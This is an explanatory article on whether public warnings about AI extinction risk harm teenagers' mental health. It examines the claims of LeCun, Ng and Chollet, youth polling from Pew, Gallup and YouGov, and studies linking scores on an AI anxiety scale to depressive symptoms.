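# Does concern about AI risk harm teenagers, and should they be told about it differently?

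## Who says that AI warnings harm teenagers, and what exactly is the claim?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some people who build AI take this possibility seriously and warn the public about it. Others in the field think the warnings themselves do harm, including to teenagers. In May 2026 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI at Meta, made this objection in an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. "A small proportion of high school students are actually kind of depressed," he said, because they have read that AI will take jobs and also wipe out humanity. He added that these students take the idea seriously and that it affects them profoundly.

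The published interview contains no number, study or individual case to support this claim. The claim is modest in scope, since LeCun spoke of only a small proportion of students, but he said that they were gloomy because they had read about extinction. That is a stronger claim than saying that some gloomy students had also read about it.

LeCun's sentence also combines two fears, extinction and job loss, which were soon separated in the retelling. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quoted the remark about extinction in full, but under a headline about job loss and with a photo caption that blamed "job apocalypse warnings" for the students' depression. Angelo also noted that no research shows how warnings about jobs affect high school students. The difference matters for checking the claim because a question about "fear of AI" will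 pick up both fears, and a seventeen-year-old choosing a degree has reasons to worry about the job market whether or not she has heard warnings about extinction.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and runs the investment firm AI Fund, said something similar before LeCun did. At Halloween 2023, he published a letter in his newsletter, The Batch, titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Ng had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it would happen. They talked about a bad actor using AI to build a bioweapon, or an AI system inadvertently driving humans to extinction, much as humans have done to other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague" and as impossible to refute as the idea that radio signals from Earth will lead aliens here to destroy us.

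Ng wrote in the letter that high school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, an education company, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. He did not report how many students said this or what they had been asked. Ng asked whether such talk was scaring young people away from good careers. Kira Learning is in AI Fund's portfolio, so he had a stake in students wanting to learn about AI. He also worried that frightened legislators would pass licensing laws that hold back open-source software.

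Ng described these students as worried, not depressed. Worry is repeated concern about a possible bad event, and it can be reasonable and harmless. Impairment begins when worry or low mood disrupts sleep, school, relationships or plans, and it is the usual line between distress and a clinical problem. A student who hears that a technology may kill people and decides to study something else has changed her plans, but she may be acting on her conscience. If the warning is badly wrong, she has lost a good career over it, which is a real harm that a mental health survey would not detect.

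Later the same year, LeCun and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a darker version of the complaint, as reported in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. LeCun argued that people who hear prophecies of doom come to believe no solution exists, so they get depressed and give up instead of looking for one. Chollet said he sometimes hears from people so certain AI will kill them within 10 to 20 years that they have stopped making long-term plans, such as saving for retirement.

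LeCun and Chollet were commenting on screenshots shared by a Twitter user called Angantýr. The screenshots showed messages from the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. One member wrote of "months of grief". Another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating, and a third felt very anxious and close to depression. If those messages are accurate, worry was impairing at least one member's daily life, so it would be wrong to dismiss the complaint as made up.

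None of this is evidence about teenagers, though. People who have given up a retirement account are adults, and the forum messages don't include ages (one writer, who had spent six months in panic trying to "save my family", sounds like an adult). Members of a campaign against AI are also a poor sample for learning how ordinary readers react. And Chollet hears from people who have stopped saving for the opposite reason, because they expect AI to bring universal abundance in 10 to 20 years. So people may be changing their plans because they believe the world is about to change beyond recognition, whether or not they expect doom.

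Across three years, the claim rests mainly on personal contact: students on a company's courses, people who get in touch with a well-known researcher, and a stranger's screenshots. This is a normal way for a problem to come to light, as when doctors notice odd cases before anyone runs a study. But such evidence can't establish how common the problem is or what causes it.

### The warnings of September 2026

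The dispute may have grown because the warnings did. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who according to Huamani (2026) had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and replies from two colleagues who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

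Such statements were not new. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading labs since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This time was different partly because senior staff still in their jobs backed the man who had left, and partly because so many people saw the warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, and reports over 110 million views of Coxon's post. A day later, Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million and complained that such posts leave the public anxious and with no idea what to do next.

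Coxon's post is an extinction warning, meaning a public statement that AI may end humanity, however likely the speaker thinks that is. It also clearly uses a catastrophic frame, which presents an issue with its worst possible outcome first. The same facts can be framed differently. Hubinger's "more than 10%" leaves a chance of up to 90% that AI does not kill everyone within the decade, and a writer could open with that number, or with what might improve it, without changing the estimate. Critics who say the warnings harm teenagers do not always make clear whether they object to the estimate or to how people announce it.

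Parents reacted quickly. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported for CNN on Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington who had left a research institute to start an organisation on AI and jobs. Kinder saw the warnings on her phone as she walked home after dropping off her four-year-old, and she stopped in the street. She knew the field well, but said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." In the same month, Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let’s have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, called on schools and parents to talk with children about AI to put them at ease with it.

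These reports establish that some adults were frightened on behalf of their children, but not what the children themselves felt. Kinder's youngest is four and was presumably too young to follow the debate. The view counts do not help much either, because they record how many times a post was displayed, not how old the viewers were or whether they read to the end. Teenagers could also pick up alarm from their parents without seeing the posts, and view counts would not capture that.

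### Harmful is not the same as false

Many critics of the September warnings disputed that they were true. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous", saying it relies on speculative technology. The computer scientist Cal Newport was just as angry but had a different objection. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the danger lies in one narrow kind of system, AI agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision, and that the companies could simply stop building it. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent by themselves, but he thinks they can still do a great deal of damage. His argument does not address how the warnings affect young people.

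Experts disagree widely on the odds of AI doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates ranging from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, estimates 10% to 20% but calls all such numbers wild guesses.

Settling that argument would not show whether the warnings harm teenagers. A true warning can make people miserable, as a cancer diagnosis does, and a false one can leave them unmoved. LeCun and Ng believe that the warnings are wrong and that they hurt people, and they tend to argue for both claims together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could also accept everything LeCun said about high school students, and conclude only that the message needs more care. LeCun himself acknowledged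 in 2023 that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it causes fear. Either side could also have selfish motives and still be right. Critics accuse the AI companies of talking up extinction to raise their valuations, and Ng was defending an industry he invests in.

Whether some distress is acceptable is an ethical question that depends partly on whether the warning is true. It comes after the factual question of whether the warning harms teenagers.

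### What would have to be true

Extinction warnings can make a teenager depressed in the way LeCun described only if several things happen in sequence. Whether each one happens is a separate question, and the answers could differ.

1. **Teenagers meet the warnings.** They read or hear that AI may end humanity, and not only that it may take jobs or help people cheat at school.
2. **They believe them.** Certainty is not required. A teenager who gives the idea a one in ten chance has believed enough to be frightened.
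3. **They worry.** The thought comes back, where for most people it might fade by the evening.
4. **They suffer impairment.** Sleep, schoolwork, friendships or plans get worse.
5. **They would have been well otherwise.** Without the warnings, the same teenager would not have had the same trouble.

Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose 90% of teenagers meet the warnings, 30% of those believe them, 40% of the believers worry repeatedly, and 10% of the worriers suffer impairment. That makes about 11 impaired teenagers in every 1,000. If 30% of them would have been fine without the warnings, then the warnings have harmed about 3 in 1,000. Among ten million teenagers, that is about 32,000, so LeCun's "small proportion" could be accurate and the harm still worth taking seriously. But an observer who counted every impaired worrier would overstate the harm more than threefold,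 and could not discover the mistake by talking to them.

The fifth link also depends on what the alternative is. LeCun's remark invites a comparison with a world in which nobody mentions extinction, which is no longer possible after 150 million views. It is more useful to compare a teenager who learns of the danger from a viral post at midnight with one who hears about it another way, such as from a teacher who can answer questions.

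### Other explanations for the same pattern

If a survey found that teenagers who expect AI to end humanity are more often depressed than their classmates, there would be at least three possible explanations besides the expectation causing the depression.

One is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Low mood makes bleak forecasts easier to believe. A student who is already depressed may read Coxon's post and find that it matches how she sees the world, while her friend dismisses it. A cross-sectional study, which measures everything at one time, can't distinguish this from a case in which the post made her depressed. A longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time, can at least establish whether the belief or the depression came first. Even if the depression came first, the warnings could still do harm, because a depressed teenager who finds a new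 reason for despair may get worse.

Exposure to AI warnings and low mood may also have a common cause. A boy who scrolls until two in the morning sees more extinction warnings than his classmates and also sleeps less, and the lost sleep may be what lowers his mood. A very anxious parent could cause both by passing on a nervous temperament and talking about AI at home. Researchers can compare teenagers with similar habits and families, but this only accounts for the causes they measured. Experiments that show a warning to randomly chosen people avoid this problem, but they usually measure reactions over minutes or days, not a depression that builds over a year.

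Selection, in which some cases come to notice and others do not, is the explanation that best fits the existing anecdotes. If 100 of 1,000 students are depressed, 200 of the 1,000 believe that AI will probably end humanity, and the two are unrelated, then about 20 of the depressed students will hold that belief by chance. Those 20 may well blame AI for their misery, and they are the ones who write to a famous researcher or post in a forum. The 180 believers who feel fine have no reason to write to anyone. Chollet could therefore receive such messages every week, and report them honestly, even if the warnings had depressed nobody.

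Selection can also hide harm. Ng heard from students who had enrolled in a Kira Learning course despite being apprehensive about AI, so he would not have heard from any who were too frightened to enroll.

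## How many teenagers worry about AI, and what do they fear?

Surveys partly solve the selection problem, because they include teenagers who feel fine as well as those who don't. Several organisations have polled young Americans about AI since 2023, and most teenagers in these polls do not expect AI to make their own lives worse. Those who expect harm mostly mention lost thinking skills and lost jobs. Some also fear that AI will escape human control or turn on people, with the share ranging from about 3% to 47% depending on how the pollster asks.

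### What teenagers expect from AI

The most useful US figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a report by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Its contractor recruited them through their parents, so the results cover only teenagers who live with a parent. 15% expected AI to have a negative impact on them personally over the next 20 years, and 36% expected a positive one. They were less optimistic about its impact on society, which 26% expected to be negative and 31% positive. About a third answered "equally positive and negative" to each question.

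These answers put a rough upper limit on how many teenagers firmly expected AI to kill them. A fifteen-year-old who is sure that AI will wipe out humanity before she turns 35 should say its impact on her will be "very negative", and only 3% of Pew's teenagers did. When asked about AI's impact on society, 8% chose "very negative". So at least 5% thought AI would be very bad for society but not very bad for them, which makes little sense if they had extinction in mind.

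The limit applies only to near-certainty, though. A teenager who sees a one in ten chance of extinction and a nine in ten chance of better medicine might reasonably answer "equally positive and negative", or say they were not sure how AI would affect them, as 17% did, and still lose sleep over the possibility of extinction.

A poll of a younger group had similar results. The survey firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of these, 14% expected AI to have mostly negative effects on their lives in the next few years, and 17% expected the same for their adult lives.

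Pew also asked the 354 teenagers who expected AI to harm society for their main reason, in their own words. About a third (34%) mentioned overreliance on AI or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and 25% mentioned jobs. Another 13% mentioned misinformation, and 13% said AI was a threat or that people would misuse it. One girl quoted by McClain and colleagues mentioned both threat and misuse, saying that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans."

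Loss of critical thinking was also the top concern, at 19%, in the Family Online Safety Institute's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), which covers 1,000 AI users aged 15 to 18. "Impact on future generations" came second at 15%, but the phrase is too vague to identify a specific fear.

The depressed students LeCun described had read about both job loss and extinction. Among the pessimists in Pew's survey, 25% mentioned jobs and only 7% called AI itself a threat. If AI is making some high school students gloomy, worry about jobs is at least as plausible a reason as fear of extinction.

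### How AI makes young people feel

Expecting harm from AI is different from feeling bad about it. Gallup asked about feelings directly in *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 conducted between 24 February and 4 March 2026. Respondents said how far they agreed with five statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me ...". Almost half (49%) agreed that AI made them curious, 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful. Anger had risen nine percentage points in a year and excitement had fallen 14, while anxiety had held steady.

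The 42% who are anxious about AI is a share of all respondents aged 14 to 29, not of teenagers alone. Of Gallup's respondents, 695 were 14 to 18 and the other 877 were young adults. The teenage figure may well be lower, because school students use AI more than the older group does (56% use it at least weekly, against 48%) and heavier users are less anxious. However, this is a guess from two averages and can't replace a separate figure for teenagers.

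The 42% figure also doesn't show what people were anxious about. A student who fears being wrongly accused of cheating counts the same as one who fears extinction. Gallup thinks the growing scepticism may reflect worries about learning and work, and its other results are consistent with this. Eight in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder for them in future, and 48% of those with jobs said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits.

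Gallup found that 60% of people who never use AI were anxious about it and 59% were angry, compared with 28% and 18% of daily users. Using AI may make it less frightening, or frightened people may avoid it.

Unlike general unease about AI, fear that it will cause human extinction may be more common among people who use it often. In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 US adults about threats to the human race. Among those who often used AI tools, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the AI users were not simply more anxious in general. Age may explain the gap if frequent users were younger, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The poll covered only adults,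 and the pattern may have changed since 2023, when far fewer people used AI. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat general unease about AI as a measure of extinction fear.

### Why 47% and 3% can both be right

In late July and early August 2024, the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, and YouGov polled 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18. TIME, which had the results first, reported that 47% were concerned that advanced AI could escape human control. More were concerned about misinformation (59%) and deepfakes (58%), which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The poll is more than two years old, so it doesn't show what teenagers think now. But its question about human control came close to the topic of existential risk from AI, which includes a permanent loss of that control, and later polls of teenagers have mostly covered other topics.

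The same poll found that 80% of teenagers thought it important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, against 77% for climate change. A photo caption in *Teens are using AI, but are worried about what it means* (Lazzaro, 2024) overstated this result, describing fears about AI that "outweigh other concerns". The three-point difference could be chance in a sample of this size, and teenagers can want lawmakers to address a risk without being afraid of it.

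In Pew's open answers, about 3.4% of all teenagers mentioned a threat or misuse, far below the 47%. They were 13% of the 26% who expected AI to harm society. Those who called AI a threat were 7% of that 26%, or about 1.8% of all teenagers. The two groups were roughly 46 and 25 people in the sample, so the true figure for the larger group could plausibly be between 2% and 5%.

One possible explanation is that people are more likely to say a danger concerns them once a pollster has named it. In its 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race on Earth, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are strictly inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will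 end. Naming the weapons must have brought something to mind that the general question had not.

For AI, however, the increase was only three points, to 46%, about the poll's margin of error. Among adults under 30, concern did not increase; 62% were concerned in general and 60% about AI. So naming AI explains little of the gap between 47% and 3%, especially for young people.

Mentioning extinction probably affects the answers more than naming AI as the cause. Even YouGov's general question brought up the end of humanity to people who may not have thought about it all month. When a later YouGov poll asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned. The share stays in the low to middle forties whether the question names AI, an unspecified technology or no cause at all. Pew mentioned no danger, so teenagers had to think of one themselves.

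People who say they are concerned about a danger on a list can also be only slightly concerned. In the 2023 poll, 25% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. In August 2025, YouGov asked adults to pick up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and only 2% picked aliens. Nuclear war was picked by 55%, and AI by 16%, or 21% among adults under 30. The questions were different, and a danger outside someone's top three can still frighten them. But the percentage fell much more for AI than for nuclear war between the two polls, which suggests that many people who say they are concerned about AI do not hold the fear very firmly.

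| Who answered | What they had to do | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults under 30, 2023 | Say how concerned they are about AI ending the human race | 60% | YouGov |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 18, 2024 | Say whether AI escaping human control concerns them | 47% | TIME |
| US adults under 30, 2025 | Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 21% | YouGov |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 2025 | Explain in their own words why AI will harm society, and mention a threat or misuse | about 3% | Pew Research Center |

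Pew's 3% is also flawed, because most teenagers never got the chance to mention a threat. Pew asked only those who expected AI to do society more harm than good, which left out the 34% who expected equal amounts of both. If that group would have mentioned a threat or misuse as often as the pessimists did, the figure for all teenagers would be about 8%. Pew also asked only for the main reason. Some teenagers gave more than one, but someone who was somewhat concerned about losing control of AI, and more concerned about chatbots doing everyone's homework, would probably have written about homework.

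*Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (Center for Digital Thriving, 2024) reports an earlier, larger survey of 1,274 Americans aged 14 to 22, conducted in October and November 2023. Those who expected AI to affect their lives badly, or both well and badly, wrote down what worried them. AI "taking over the world" was one of the main themes, along with jobs, stolen creative work, misinformation and privacy. Many wrote little more than that AI was taking over, and some mentioned *The Terminator*. One young man feared that AI would "conquer humans like a robot uprising". The report gives no percentage for this theme, and the people it quotes on it were all 18 to 22. Even so, young people were raising the idea without the survey suggesting it almost three years before Coxon's post.

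The share of teenagers who see AI as a danger to humanity is therefore probably higher than 3%, but far fewer than 47% worry about it regularly. Similarly, 27% of adult voters say, when asked, that extinction from AI is likely, but only 6% rank AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Young adults are gloomier than teenagers

News stories about "young people" and AI often rely on surveys of adults under 30, who are considerably more pessimistic than teenagers. Pew asked adults its 20-year question in February 2026, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

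| Expect AI to have a negative impact on | Ages 13–17 (autumn 2025) | Ages 18–29 (February 2026) | Ages 65 and over (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 26% | 48% | 35% |
| Themselves | 15% | 37% | 28% |

Teenagers were less pessimistic than adults of any age. The adults answered four months later, and opinion may have become more negative in between, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Common Sense Media surveyed children in March 2026, after Pew surveyed adults, and these children were about as likely to expect AI to harm their own lives as Pew's teenagers had been the previous autumn. But fewer of them expected mostly good effects (26%, against 36% of Pew's teenagers), and some were only nine.

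Worry about jobs is a more likely reason. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found in June 2026 that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier. Many people in their twenties are looking for a first job or trying to keep one, while a fourteen-year-old can worry about that later. If this is right, today's teenagers will become gloomier about AI as they approach the job market, whatever anyone tells them about extinction.

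Concern among young adults has also been rising for years. In the June survey, 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 47% in 2025 and 31% in 2021. For adults over 30, most of the increase came before the end of 2023. Pew measured the rise among young adults in June, so the warnings of September 2026 can't have caused it. Earlier warnings may have contributed, and so may three years of seeing AI write essays and fill social media with fake pictures.

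### After September, and outside the United States

All of these polls predate Coxon's resignation. No pollster appears to have surveyed teenagers and published the results since then, so nobody knows whether the most widely seen extinction warning so far changed what teenagers believe. Among adults, YouGov found that the share concerned about AI ending the human race had already risen during 2025.

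Surveys from other countries are mostly about how teenagers use AI. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* reports on a late 2025 survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Daily chatbot use was more common among the Brazilians (46%) than the Americans (36%). In Europe, Google and the consultancy Livity surveyed more than 7,000 teenagers in seven countries, and 40% of them used AI daily or almost daily, according to eWeek's *Google Study*. Google also sponsored the Digital Wellness Lab's survey. Its sponsorship doesn't make the answers wrong, but a company that sells AI has little reason to fund questions about whether AI will cause human extinction.

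Most of the figures in this section are American. Fear of AI could be more common in countries where the news covers warnings about it more, or where jobs are scarcer, but the surveys so far can't show whether it is.

### What pollsters have not measured

LeCun's claim assumes first that teenagers encounter the warnings, and the polls offer little evidence on whether they do. Pew found that 58% of teenagers had heard or read "a lot" about AI, but that could have been tips on using it for homework. None of these pollsters has published figures on how many teenagers have heard that AI may end humanity, or how likely they think that is.

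There are also no figures on how often teenagers think about extinction, how strong the fear is or how it affects their daily lives. A girl who has just thought of AI escaping human control for the first time and a girl who has thought of it every night since September can both be "somewhat concerned". A pollster could tell them apart with fairly ordinary questions, such as on how many of the past 14 days they thought about AI ending humanity, and whether the thought ever kept them from sleeping, working or seeing friends. It would help to ask about their mood before mentioning AI, and to ask the same teenagers again some months later.

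Such a survey would also have to be large. In the earlier hypothetical example, extinction warnings harmed about 3 in every 1,000 teenagers. A poll the size of Pew's would include four or five such teenagers, too few to distinguish from chance.

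## Is there evidence that fear of AI damages young people's mental health?

Pollsters have asked young people whether AI worries them, but not whether the worry makes them ill. Psychologists and doctors have started to study this, and they find that people who are more anxious about AI tend to have more symptoms of depression. The link is modest, and the studies covered adults and university students, not schoolchildren. They looked at a general unease about AI in which fear of extinction plays almost no part.

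### The study in which 96% feared death

The most alarming figure comes from *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), for which Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% had a fear of death, which they connected with rapid progress in AI, and warned of a "psychiatric pandemic".

Alkhalifah and colleagues used a questionnaire that psychologists had designed to measure existential anxiety in general, meaning unease about death, fate, guilt, condemnation, emptiness and whether life has meaning. Its 13 yes-or-no statements include "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". They kept the wording and put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of every statement. A woman who has thought about death every day since her father's heart attack would probably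 answer yes with or without those words, and she would count towards the 96%.

The scoring also raised the figure slightly. Two of the statements are about death, and the published totals show that people were counted as anxious if they gave an anxious answer to either one. About 90% said that they often had anxious thoughts about death. The other 6% were counted only because they did not agree that they were free of anxiety about death because they were "prepared for whatever it may bring".

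The study had no comparison group that saw the statements without the prefix, which would have isolated the effect of AI, but its data allow a rougher check. Nearly half of the sample (143 people) said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT. They scored 8.62 out of 13 on average, almost the same as the 65 people who had tried it, who scored 8.65. If AI were causing the anxiety, the people who did not know about it should have been less anxious.

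Some of the answers are hard to believe. Although the team had excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, 82% of participants answered no to "I know life has meaning". Most participants were Saudi and the questionnaire was in English, so some may have misunderstood it, or the team may have made an error when coding the answers. The 73 participants under 20 had the lowest average score of any age group (7.60), so even taken at face value, the results don't show that AI frightens the young most.

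### What the AI anxiety scale measures

Other researchers use a questionnaire specifically about AI, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed and first tested in Taiwan. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the ratings add up to a score between 21 and 147. Most studies use "AI anxiety" to mean this score. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) lists all 21 statements, which fall into four parts.

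| Part of the scale | Statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI products, reading the instructions, taking a course, failing to keep up |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking jobs, replacing people, or making them lazy and dependent |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, robots becoming autonomous |
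| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike robots being eerie, intimidating or frightening |

None of the statements mentions human extinction. The closest are about AI getting out of control and robots becoming autonomous, but a person could agree with the first while thinking of a self-driving car that crashes. The name "sociotechnical blindness" is also loaded. It means forgetting that AI systems depend on the people who build and run them, so the scale's designers treated fear of autonomous AI partly as a misunderstanding.

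A student who is terrified that AI will cause human extinction can score lower than one who doesn't believe it could. Suppose she strongly agrees that AI could replace people, get out of control and make robots autonomous, but she enjoys using it and strongly disagrees with the other 18 statements. She scores 39, well below the German adult average of 69.6. Her classmate doesn't believe AI could cause extinction, but he hates learning new software and expects AI to take his job. If he gives a 6 to each of the 14 statements about learning and jobs, and a 1 to everything else, he scores 91.

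Another scale would better distinguish between kinds of AI anxiety. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by a South Korean psychiatrist, reports that Li and Huang proposed eight kinds in 2020, including anxiety about existential risk. But the researchers who have compared AI anxiety with depression in Germany and China used Wang and Wang's scale.

Hajek and colleagues point out that Wang and Wang's scale has no agreed cut-off above which AI anxiety counts as a problem. Researchers can therefore use it to tell whether one group is more anxious than another, but not how many people are anxious enough to need help.

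### The link with depression

Hajek and colleagues surveyed 3,270 German adults aged 18 to 74 in January 2025. They used a standard questionnaire to measure depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks and found a correlation of 0.32 with AI anxiety, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, AI anxiety accounts for about a tenth of the variation in depressive symptoms. Its correlation with symptoms of general anxiety was similar, at 0.34. Earlier studies they cite found much stronger correlations between general anxiety and fear of war (0.64) or of the coronavirus pandemic (0.76).

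The participants closest in age to teenagers were Chinese students with an average age of 19.6. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students*, surveyed 1,108 first- and second-year students at one university in Fujian between May and October 2025. AI anxiety and depressive symptoms correlated at 0.33, almost the same as in Germany. On a two-question measure of depression with a total score from 0 to 6, students with high AI anxiety scored an estimated 0.62 points higher than those with low anxiety. The team cautioned against reading this small difference as a clinically meaningful change.

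These students also rated how much social media exhausted them. This social media fatigue had a correlation of 0.66 with AI anxiety, twice as strong as the link between AI anxiety and depression. When Wu and colleagues controlled for social media fatigue, age and gender, the link between AI anxiety and depression fell to about 0.25, as one would expect if the two partly shared a cause. The team did not measure sleep, temperament or money troubles, any of which might explain more of the remaining link.

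Unexpectedly, AI anxiety was more strongly linked to depression among students who placed themselves and their families higher on the social ladder. Wu and colleagues suggest that these students have more to lose if AI devalues the careers they were counting on. That explanation is a guess, because a fear about jobs wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern in all four parts of the scale, including the one about finding robots creepy.

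### Which comes first?

Jin, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, tried to work out the direction of the link. In November 2025 they gave 1,610 students aged 18 to 30 the AI anxiety scale and a nine-question depression questionnaire. Instead of comparing total scores, they used network analysis to find pairs of answers that went together even after allowing for all the others. The items most strongly connected to the other questionnaire were fatigue, on the depression side, and fear of falling behind in AI, on the anxiety side. A student who is tired all the time may well feel unable to keep up with a new technology.

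They then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which arrows connect the points. The arrows between depression and AI anxiety started at depression, the reverse of what LeCun suggested. One led from fatigue to fear of falling behind, and another from poor concentration to fear of humanlike AI.

The direction of the arrows is uncertain. To test them, Jin and colleagues redrew the network 10,000 times from random resamples of the same students. The connection between fatigue and falling behind appeared in 90% of the networks, so it is fairly reliable, but the probability that the arrow pointed from fatigue to falling behind was just 0.55, close to chance. The figure for the other arrow was 0.63. This type of model also rules out loops, so it could never show depression and AI anxiety making each other worse. Jin and colleagues say that the arrows are not evidence of what came first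 or what caused what.

Only a longitudinal study could show whether fear of AI comes before poor mental health or after it, and Jo's review, published in August 2026, describes most of the research on AI anxiety as cross-sectional. Researchers have, however, followed young people over time to study dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The distressed adolescents had turned to AI for escape and company. Teenagers who depend on AI are not necessarily afraid of it, so we can learn little about fear from this study, but it is a reason not to assume that AI use comes before depression.

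Following people over time does not help much if researchers don't measure their symptoms at the start. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* measured students' dependence on AI in January 2026 and their anxiety symptoms in June, but did not measure their anxiety symptoms in January. A student who was anxious in June may have been just as anxious before.

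### What clinicians report

Doctors who write about fear of AI describe things that questionnaires miss, but so far they have published only opinion. In *AI and Existential Dread*, a short paper from the University of Toledo's medical college, Edgington and Nelson (2026) write that mental health providers are beginning to hear young people say they fear being "replaceable or unnecessary". They give no cases or numbers and do not name the clinics. They worry that a teenager who sees AI write a better essay than hers may wonder what she is good for, at the age when she is working out who she is. That could be a serious problem for her, but it is different from fearing that everyone will die, and she could feel it without ever having seen an extinction warning.

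Edgington and Nelson do make one practical point that applies to any fear about AI. They advise clinicians to ask open questions about AI when an adolescent seems to have lost motivation or feels that everything is futile, because standard intake forms may not cover the subject. If clinicians have not been asking, some cases may have gone unnoticed.

Jo comes closer to LeCun's claim. One of her five types of AI anxiety is "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future", which includes fear for human survival. She writes that public debates, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen it. But Jo was reviewing other people's work and reports no patients of her own. Her examples of anxious thoughts for therapists to work on are about jobs and competence, such as "AI will replace my job".

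Jo cautions that AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis and that the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms is limited. She suggests treating it as a source of stress that can set off or worsen problems in people who are already vulnerable. If so, a warning could badly harm a few teenagers and leave most of the others unaffected, and a survey that compared only averages might not detect the harm. Jo also wants clinicians to separate reasonable concern from illness by looking at how the fear affects a person's sleep, schoolwork and relationships, and whether it is out of proportion to the actual threat. It is difficult to judge whether fear of extinction is out of proportion, because experts disagree so widely about the threat.

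### Young people who change their plans

Some students have told researchers that AI is making them reconsider their future. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of computing students, one was so worried about his career that he was thinking of switching subjects. "It's my interest... but I don't know," he said. Another had noticed people his age deciding that they would never get a job and might as well give up, and then letting AI do their coursework.

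This resembles the resignation that LeCun and Chollet complained about in 2023, but it is about the job market. The student who described it was also talking about other people, some of whom he thought were using pessimism as an excuse. One person in *Stuck in a Spiral* was considering changing their subject of study, which shows that fear about AI and careers can lead someone to consider this, but not how often it does.

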